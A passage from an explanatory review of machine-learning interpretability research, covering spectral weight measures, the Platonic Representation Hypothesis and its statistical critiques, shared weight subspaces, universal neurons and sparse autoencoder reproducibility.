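Published networks differ in many ways at once, so Loftus trained his own in two controlled experiments. In the first, he replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels for handwritten digits with random ones, in 21 steps with three seeds each. In the second, he kept the labels clean and trained 180 configurations that differed in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). He then measured how well each quantity predicted test accuracy, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. Each prediction came from a fit that excluded the case being predicted.

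| Predictor | R² with varying label noise | R² with varying training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank (how evenly the eigenvalues are spread) | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

The exponent detected corrupted labels very well but was a poor guide for choosing training settings, where the norm did slightly better. Loftus attributes the first result to memorisation. Random labels have no common pattern, so the network has to change its weights in many directions. After training on fully shuffled labels, 76% of the eigenvalues in the first layer lay beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge, compared with 6.4% after training on real labels. The exponent was 3.5 for the shuffled labels and 2.1 for the real ones.

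The second experiment was a hard test for any predictor because accuracy varied only between 91.1% and 98.6%. The first was easier because label noise strongly affects accuracy, so any measure that tracks the noise will also predict accuracy. The best measure depended on the architecture, and in a ResNet-18 it was the effective rank of a middle layer. Picking the best layer and measure after seeing the results makes a predictor look more reliable than it is.

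Preen and Smith tested a different use. They trained networks of various depths and widths on images and tabular data, then attacked them to find out whether particular records had been in the training set. The attack requires 64 extra networks for comparison, so a warning sign that takes little compute would be useful.

One WeightWatcher measure, stable rank, correlated strongly and positively with the attack's overall success. Another, which combines the exponent with the size of the eigenvalues, correlated negatively with success when the attacker could mistake only one non-member in 1,000 for a member. Both correlations were stronger than the one for the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

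These results suggest that the eigenvalues contain information about memorisation, but they provide little evidence about power laws. Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, for the two-by-two matrix above. Computing it involves no power-law fit, so it could be just as useful if the eigenvalues followed a log-normal distribution.

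## Whether growing models converge on one representation

Networks with different weights can still arrange their inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this similarity grows as models become larger and more capable. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data, tasks and even modalities converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the things that cast them. The hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that networks share a power law, because it requires their representations to have the same geometry up to rotation.

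Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which could lead them to the same one.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At the end of ideal training, the inner product of two representations (the sum of the products of matching activations) is

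⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If cars and roads occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.1. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their two captions do, so a network trained on images and a network trained on captions end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant, and the same distances. The proof needs this one-to-one correspondence, which real data lack. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

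### Two similarity measures

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same n inputs. When one network processes images and the other text, an image and its caption count as one input.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest inputs. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

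score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all pairs of inputs at once. The first step is to subtract from each activation its average over the n inputs. If K_ij is then the inner product of inputs i and j in network A, and L_ij is the same quantity in network B, linear CKA is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all i and j, including i = j. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and rotating a representation changes neither.

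The two measures can give very different answers. Suppose that each network has a single neuron and that the inputs are two photographs each of cars, dogs and boats, with these invented activations:

| | Cars | Dogs | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Network B | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

In both networks, the nearest neighbour of every photograph is the other photograph of the same kind, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. With one neuron per network, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of activations, which is only 0.25. Both networks group the photographs the same way but arrange the groups differently.

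### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Apart from CLIP, which learns from captioned images, the vision models had trained without captions. For each pair of models, the researchers computed the neighbour score with k = 10 between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

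This score rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, but reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with large differences left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more test tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the models shared one small design and were trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic. The result may therefore partly reflect differences in training data rather than capability.

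CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. Huh and colleagues considered CKA too strict because it depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a reasonable argument for the neighbour score. But the hypothesis is about a shared representation, and two networks can have the same neighbours without sharing their whole geometry, as the example with six photographs shows.

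### Width raises CKA by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are large. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer.

Suppose two networks respond to each of n inputs with random noise, in the form of d activations drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Within each network, the inner product of an input's activation vector with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. The inner product of the vectors for two different inputs is a sum of d random products, which averages zero and is typically about √d in size.

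The sum of K_ij² therefore contains about nd² from the n inputs compared with themselves and about n²d from the other pairs. The sum of L_ij² is the same. In the numerator of CKA, the n self-comparisons again contribute about nd², while the products from the other pairs are positive as often as negative and largely cancel. This leaves

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

In the study by Gröger and colleagues, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance scores over this range are:

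| d/n | Activations, for 1,024 inputs | CKA of pure noise | Neighbour score of pure noise, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | about 190 | 0.16 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Width does not affect the neighbour score in this way. Each of an input's ten neighbours in one network has a 10/1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, however many activations the networks have.

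Real activations are not independent noise, and they may vary mainly along far fewer directions than the network's width allows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after random pairing as √(r_A r_B)/(n − 1), where r is the effective number of directions in each network. Two wide networks with only 20 effective directions each would score about 0.02 by chance. The problem can therefore be as large as the table shows, but it may be smaller in a typical pair.

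The problem occurs in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths from the same families, always using 1,024 images. The greater the combined width of two models, the higher the CKA score they tended to need to rule out chance, with a correlation of 0.88.

### Depth raises the maximum

The other cause is the search over layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 possible pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If all the scores were independent draws from the same bell curve, the highest of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real increase is smaller, but comparing deeper networks still gives more chances of a high score.

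Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial networks whose layers contained only noise. The highest CKA score was clearly larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects together can make models seem to converge as they grow.

### A permutation test for the whole procedure

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare the real score with scores from mismatched images and captions:

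1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort the real and shuffled maxima together, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.

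If s is the real maximum and τ is the threshold, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Shuffling keeps each network's width and the spread of its activations but breaks the link between images and captions. Step 3 matters because the artificial data must go through the same selection as the real data. The test by Clauset and colleagues fits a new power law to every artificial data set for the same reason. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, the scores of pure noise still rose with depth.

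### Which trends survive calibration

They applied the test to the original 1,024 images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
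| Procrustes (the mismatch left after the best rotation; 48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were more alike than chance would predict on both kinds of measure. The convergence claim concerns whether similarity increases with capability, and calibration reduced that increase. Gröger and colleagues write that the trend in global measures "largely disappears", though a positive correlation of 0.45 remains. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so they provide much less evidence about a trend than 204 independent observations would.

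Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on their whole geometry must also agree on neighbours, but networks that agree on neighbours may still differ in the rest of their geometry.

They add that the distances to those neighbours differ between networks. Their evidence is that most pairs of models scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. This evidence is weak because raw scores at that setting are near 1 for almost any pair of wide networks, leaving little room to detect a real match.

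### Larger data sets

A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the set, and some may have little to do with the picture. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets, first one million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web. They removed near-duplicates because these would have made agreement too easy.

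In the set of 15 million, the neighbour score for the vision model DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. In a small set, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car available. A large set offers better matches, so the vision model may match the photograph with a car in the same pose while the language model matches it with a caption that names the same make.

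Pairs of models from the same modality, such as two language models of different sizes, still agreed in the larger sets, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for images and text also remained stable when k was kept at 1% of n, the size of the data set. With 15 million inputs, this is 150,000 neighbours for each picture, enough to cover a broad category.

Relative to chance, agreement on ten neighbours increased with the number of inputs. The chance score is k/(n − 1), so the observed score was about 14 times chance with 1,024 inputs and about 12,000 times chance with 15 million. Koepke and colleagues, who give a lower multiple of about 800, reply that this ratio is irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their objection to full convergence is right, but the ratio does show that the models share some information even at the finest level tested.

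The level of detail also affects whether better language models match the vision model more closely. With one million pairs and k = 10, they no longer did. The trend returned when k was 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%.

They then checked whether newer models continue the original trend by comparing 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted lines relating similarity to benchmark results for the models Huh and colleagues had used. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, these lines predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. The similarity levelled off for all four sizes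 of DINOv2, but better vision models might still raise it.

### How much of the fall is a change of scale

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in the neighbour score to a change of scale. If k stays at 10 while the data set grows, a point's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so the test requires agreement on finer distinctions. Scores from data sets of different sizes therefore measure agreement at different scales.

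They measured this effect on between 256 and 16,384 captioned photographs. The median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rate of decline depended on the type of pair:

| Type of pair | Median slope of log score against log n | Approximate effect of doubling the data set |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | falls by a third |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | falls by 14% |
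| One language model, two seeds | −0.01 | falls by 1% |
| Chance | −1.00 | halves |

Median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when k was the same share of the data set (k/n). Researchers should therefore compare neighbour scores at the same k/n.

The change of scale explains why the score falls, but it does not restore the claim of a single shared representation. Two networks with the same representation would agree on both coarse and fine distinctions. As the distinctions became finer, the score for two seeds of one language model barely changed, but the score for vision and language models dropped steeply. Both teams' measurements indicate that vision and language models agree much better at a coarse scale than at a fine one.

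### Relations and distances

CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs, while the neighbour score covers only close ones. CKA also uses numerical similarities, while the neighbour score uses only which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues attributed to the first difference what may be due to the second.

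To separate them, they needed a measure that covers the whole data set but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

This score generally rose with model size on the same 204 pairs, after the same calibration. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbour score did (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs across the whole data set, not only within neighbourhoods.

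They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link received the weight

w = exp(−|ln D_A − ln D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ here sets how much mismatch the score tolerates. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The table gives the share of the original calibrated score that remained:

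| τ | Neighbours | Spanning-tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores must fall as the requirement becomes stricter, so the decline alone is weak evidence about convergence. But the increase in scores with model size also weakened, for both neighbours and links. This is better evidence that models do not converge on distances than the narrow version of CKA provides.

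The evidence for convergence across the whole data set is less convincing. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left out that link, adding it would create a loop, and removing a longer link from the loop would make the tree shorter. In the example with six photographs, each tree has five links, and the two networks share the three that join the pairs of cars, dogs and boats. They therefore score 0.6 even though they arrange the pairs differently.

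In the real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not show that this agreement grows with model size. The spanning-tree result therefore mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours.

### Whether calibration can hide a real trend

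Shi and colleagues also question the finding that convergence in CKA largely disappears. The permutation test bases its threshold on the highest shuffled score over all pairs of layers. For CKA, this score tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers with the best real match.

Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so calibration reverses their order. If the higher threshold comes from layers that are not involved in the best match, the reversal is not evidence that the larger model is less similar.

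They tested four families of language models and measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Highest raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in global geometry remains an open question.

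Their own results are also inconclusive. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. When they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, the LLaMA trend reversed, which they had not predicted.

How the data are prepared can determine whether a trend is positive or negative. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activations before rescaling each representation to the same length. The trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ were then 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the representations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour score passed the permutation test, but passing does not rule out a trend that depends on how the data are prepared.

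The two teams also disagree about the chance-corrected version of CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 within each family. According to Shi and colleagues' formula, chance scores for this version average zero and have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so calibration should hardly change its scores. The teams measure trends differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

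### What captions leave out

An image usually contains details that its caption omits, so the captions rather than the models might limit agreement. Huh and colleagues suggested that two modalities can match only as far as they carry the same information. In a preliminary test, they found higher scores with longer captions.

Koepke and colleagues extended this work with detailed captions of up to 500 words for photographs in 1,000 categories. Agreement improved as captions lengthened, but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. They used the agreement between two vision models as a practical ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA, but only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all pairs of photographs by distance and compares the two rankings.

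CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the photographs vary most, and these mainly reflect broad categories. The other measure is more sensitive to the remaining structure. Vision models agreed well with each other on that structure, as did language models, so it is not just noise. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models organise fine details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

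They also tested data that did not pair each image with a single caption, using up to 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption. The neighbour score fell, but this is poor evidence against convergence, because an image's nearest neighbours may now be other images of the same caption, while the text has no equivalent set of near-copies. The score then partly measures how many versions of each item the data set contains.

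### Versions of the hypothesis

Later papers often cite the hypothesis in its broad form, but the results support some versions of it much better than others:

| Version | Support |
|---|---|
| Capable models have the same distances between inputs | Only the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues; the tests by You and colleagues count against it |
| Models become more alike in global geometry | Unresolved: the trend weakens in the analysis by Gröger and colleagues but persists at fixed layers in that by Shi and colleagues |
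| Models increasingly agree on neighbours in a small data set | Good for the original models, but Koepke and colleagues find that it levels off on several benchmarks for newer ones |
| Vision and language models share broad categories | Strong, including in data sets of millions |
| Vision and language models share fine distinctions | Weak: agreement is above chance but very low |

None of these versions establishes what the models converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the shared "Platonic object" would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest reading that models learn a similar statistical model of whatever generates their data from a philosophical claim about representation and reality. Similar internal structures alone do not establish the philosophical claim.

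Even the modest reading needs evidence of what causes the similarity. A calibrated score above zero rules out chance but not other explanations, such as architecture, which researchers can check with untrained networks. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising because the models' internet training data overlap.

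## Shared weight subspaces and recurring neurons

A study of many models can provide less evidence than its size suggests, because many of the models may share an origin. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reported a shared structure in the weights of more than 1,200 networks, but most of these began as copies of a few pretrained models. An earlier search for matching neurons in GPT-2 compared only five networks, but each was trained from a different seed, which makes them better evidence for a claim about all training runs than hundreds of copies would be.

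### Finding a shared subspace

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few fixed directions, like a flat sheet within a room. Kaushik and colleagues claim that each layer of an architecture has a subspace with few dimensions, and that training brings the layer's weights close to it "regardless of initialization, task, or domain".

Their largest data set of known origin consists of 500 low-rank adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers than W. In these adapters, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The method works on one layer at a time:

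1. Collect the layer's weights from every model, write them as rows of numbers and stack all the rows in one table. For matrix A, 500 adapters give 8,000 rows.
2. Subtract an average from the table.
3. Find the direction along which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
4. Keep the first few directions, either a fixed number or enough to reach a chosen share of the variance.
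5. Rebuild each model by replacing every row with the closest combination of these directions.

For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variance. Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt adapters for nine tasks they had excluded when computing the directions. On a score for overlap with reference answers, the rebuilt adapters reached 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other adapters and 72.3 when they came from 450. The original adapters scored 73.7. In a similar test on five unseen vision transformers, a type of image classifier, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. Such results are useful for compression because a user can store the directions once and keep only a few coefficients for each model.

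### Which models share an ancestor

| Models | Number | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | one pretrained model |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | unclear |
| GPT-2 | 177 | fine-tuned from pretrained GPT-2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 50 | fine-tuned from pretrained LLaMA3-8B |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | fine-tuned from pretrained Flan-T5 |
| StyleGAN2 (image generator) | 20 | some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
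| Geometry Distributions (3D shape generator) | 20 | from scratch |
| ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 9 | from scratch |

Kaushik and colleagues call the vision transformers "randomly initialized" in one place but list them in another among fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. A commenter in *The universal weight subspace hypothesis*, a Hacker News thread started by lukeplato (2025), objected that the vision transformers are all fine-tuned copies of one base model. Another commenter compared the result to human genetics, where a few directions capture most of the variation because people share ancestors.

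### Why 500 copies can be one observation

Suppose that only one in five training runs from scratch produces some property, and that fine-tuning always preserves it. If a base model has the property, all 500 of its fine-tuned copies will have it too. A researcher who treats the copies as independent would calculate the probability of this result as 0.2^500, or less than one in 10^349. The real probability is one in five, because the only chance event was the training of the base model.

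If 500 independent training runs all produced the property, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that more than 99.4% of training runs produce it. With one success, the researcher could say only that more than 5% do. Five separately trained networks that all have the property would raise this lower limit to 55%.

Copies are usually not identical, so their number may still count for something. If any two copies have a correlation of ρ in the quantity of interest, the average over n copies is about as informative as

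n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 500 copies this is 1 when ρ is 1, about 2 when ρ is 0.5, and about 10 when ρ is 0.1.

Shared ancestry can also create a shared subspace directly. Suppose a base model's weights in one layer form a vector of length 100, and each of 500 fine-tuning runs adds a change of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. The base model's direction then accounts for 10,000/10,001, or 99.99%, of the total squared length, so a single direction fits all 500 models almost perfectly even though the fine-tuning runs have nothing in common. Subtracting the base model would reveal this, because each remaining direction would account for only about 0.2% of the rest. Kaushik and colleagues describe the average in their algorithm as a mean over all entries, which is a single number, and subtracting it would leave the base model in the data.

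The Mistral adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the changes. But all 500 adapters modify the same fixed weights, which partly determine which changes are useful. The number of independent observations therefore depends on the claim. Because the adapters cover 500 tasks, they are substantial evidence about how Mistral-7B adapts to similar new tasks, but they provide only one observation about whether separately pretrained models share a subspace.

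Dravid's *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* makes a narrower claim of this kind. It fits one subspace to the weights of more than 60,000 copies of an image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person, and uses that subspace to create and edit identities. Because the paper presents this as a space of customised models, their common origin is not a problem.

### The comparisons in the study

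Kaushik and colleagues compared their results with a reference curve for models whose weights lie in independent subspaces. Fine-tuned copies of one model would differ from this curve even if separate training runs did not converge, so the comparison cannot distinguish convergence from similarity inherited from a shared starting model.

They also rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions, and the rebuilt adapters performed much worse. This is a weak control because the method had already selected the directions that account for most of the variance. The tests on held-out models are better because they show that the directions work for new tasks, but a held-out adapter still shares a base model with the 450 adapters that supplied the directions.

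The networks trained from scratch offer a more relevant test. In the ResNet-50 experiment, Kaushik and colleagues used nine networks trained on different image collections, including faces, medical scans and house numbers. They rebuilt each of five networks using directions from the other eight. When they kept 90% of the variance, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.4%.

However, the method treats each convolutional filter, or kernel, as a separate row. A 3 × 3 kernel becomes nine numbers, so all such kernels fit in a nine-dimensional space whatever the network has learned. A 1 × 1 kernel becomes one number, which a single direction reproduces exactly. In a standard ResNet-50, 36 of the 52 convolution layers after the first have 1 × 1 kernels, so the procedure leaves most layers unchanged.

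The 3 × 3 kernels still have some regularity. Kaushik and colleagues needed 2.1 million coefficients to keep 80% of the variance. A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million such kernels, so each needs fewer than two coefficients on average, whereas a kernel of independent random numbers would need eight. Trained networks therefore seem to share typical filter shapes, perhaps because neighbouring points in images tend to be similar. But shuffling the kernels within a layer would ruin the network without changing the directions that capture this variance, so we can learn little from the result about whether the networks share features or circuits. The StyleGAN2 experiment treats kernels the same way.

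The 3D generators are more informative because the method uses their full weight matrices and each model learned a different shape from scratch. After reconstruction, the average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. Kaushik and colleagues included the target model when computing the directions for the reconstructions they illustrate, so those reconstructions don't show whether the subspace extends to a new training run.

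Kaushik and colleagues also prove that two separately trained networks will have similar subspaces under certain conditions. One condition is that training selects the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. They acknowledge that nobody has established this for nonlinear networks in general.

### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They chose these conditions to make matching neurons more likely. If few neurons recur when only the seed changes, even fewer should recur after larger changes.

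They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With about 98,000 candidates per model, the best match can look impressive by chance, so they repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. The mixed layer contains nearly the same information, but its individual neurons no longer have any special role. The excess correlation of neuron i is

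average over models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one).

If a neuron's highest correlations average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they noted that this threshold is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this definition, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

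The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some respond to a particular word and others to the position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, some neurons respond most strongly to that letter and next most strongly to tokens that begin with it. Many of the 1,253 neurons are near-duplicates, so the number of distinct features they represent is smaller. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text.

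The distribution of neuron types across layers recurred more consistently than individual neurons did. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise the probability of related words became more common in the second half of the network, and neurons that lower it became much more common near the end. Five Pythia models of different sizes had largely the same pattern. Layers at similar depths can therefore have similar functions in different networks, even if most individual neurons have no close counterpart.

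*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found that universal neurons appear early in training. More than 80% remained universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse. These results do not establish that each neuron plays the same part in the same circuit in every model.

### Sparse autoencoders and their own seeds

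A search for matching neurons could miss shared features that are spread over several neurons. To find these, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few candidate features from a large learned dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and matched their features one to one to maximize average similarity. They did this matching twice, once using the weights that detect features and once using the weights that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means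 perpendicular ones.

Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features, and those trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared only 30%. In a comparison of one Pythia autoencoder with eight others, about 35% of its features had no match in any of them. Some unmatched features were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

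The language model was the same each time, so these figures reflect differences between the autoencoders. If two language models' dictionaries differ, the cause may therefore be the autoencoders rather than the models. The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the older type of autoencoder used in such work. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

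A shared seed can also create a false match. Google DeepMind trained each autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection separately but used the same seed for all of them, so their random starting weights were not independent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this choice.

Two autoencoders can have few features in common and still find the same subspace. Suppose one has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.67, so none counts as shared, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that this happens in practice. Features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed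 to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little individual effect but reflected subspaces that did reappear. These results support shared subspaces better than a single list of features, but they concern autoencoders rather than separately trained language models.

### Counting lineages

The simplest remedy for shared ancestry is to count pretraining runs instead of models. Researchers can average the results within each lineage (all the models descended from one run) and estimate the error from the differences between lineages. This requires records of where models came from. For example, a model description in Hugging Face's *Model-J* collection lists the base model, the training data and the seed.

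Tests on held-out models should leave out whole lineages. Fine-tuned copies usually keep the neuron order of their base model, which makes their weights look more alike than those of separately trained networks. To test the subspace hypothesis, researchers could compute directions from the descendants of one vision transformer and use them to rebuild the weights of descendants of another with the same architecture but a different seed. They would first have to match the neurons between the two lineages, because neuron order depends on the seed.

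Training models from new random seeds gives the clearest answer but takes a lot of compute for large models. Smaller collections with a known training history can help. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* describes 250 models whose creators controlled both pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers can use such a collection to check whether models from different pretraining runs share more structure than a null model predicts, and to measure how much more similar models from the same run are.

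The five GPT-2 models were trained from different seeds but on the same data, so comparing them cannot show whether a result holds for other training data. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested a claim that image classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images all learn similar representations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more resistant classifiers had more similar representations on four different measures. On two smaller data sets, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant trend. Even on ImageNet, the more resistant classifiers agreed less often about what ordinary photographs showed.

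## Structure that also appears in untrained networks

Architecture and data can make networks alike without any training, so a network with random weights is the natural control for a claim about learning. This control keeps the architecture, inputs and method of analysis the same and removes only the effect of training.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots where the signal appeared to track the photographs. It tested many small volumes of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a threshold of 0.05, for example, about 500 would pass by chance.

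Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recount the episode and argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Their "dead salmons" are cases in which a method returns an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases. In the harder ones, a score is far above chance, but a random network scores just as well. They propose this test:

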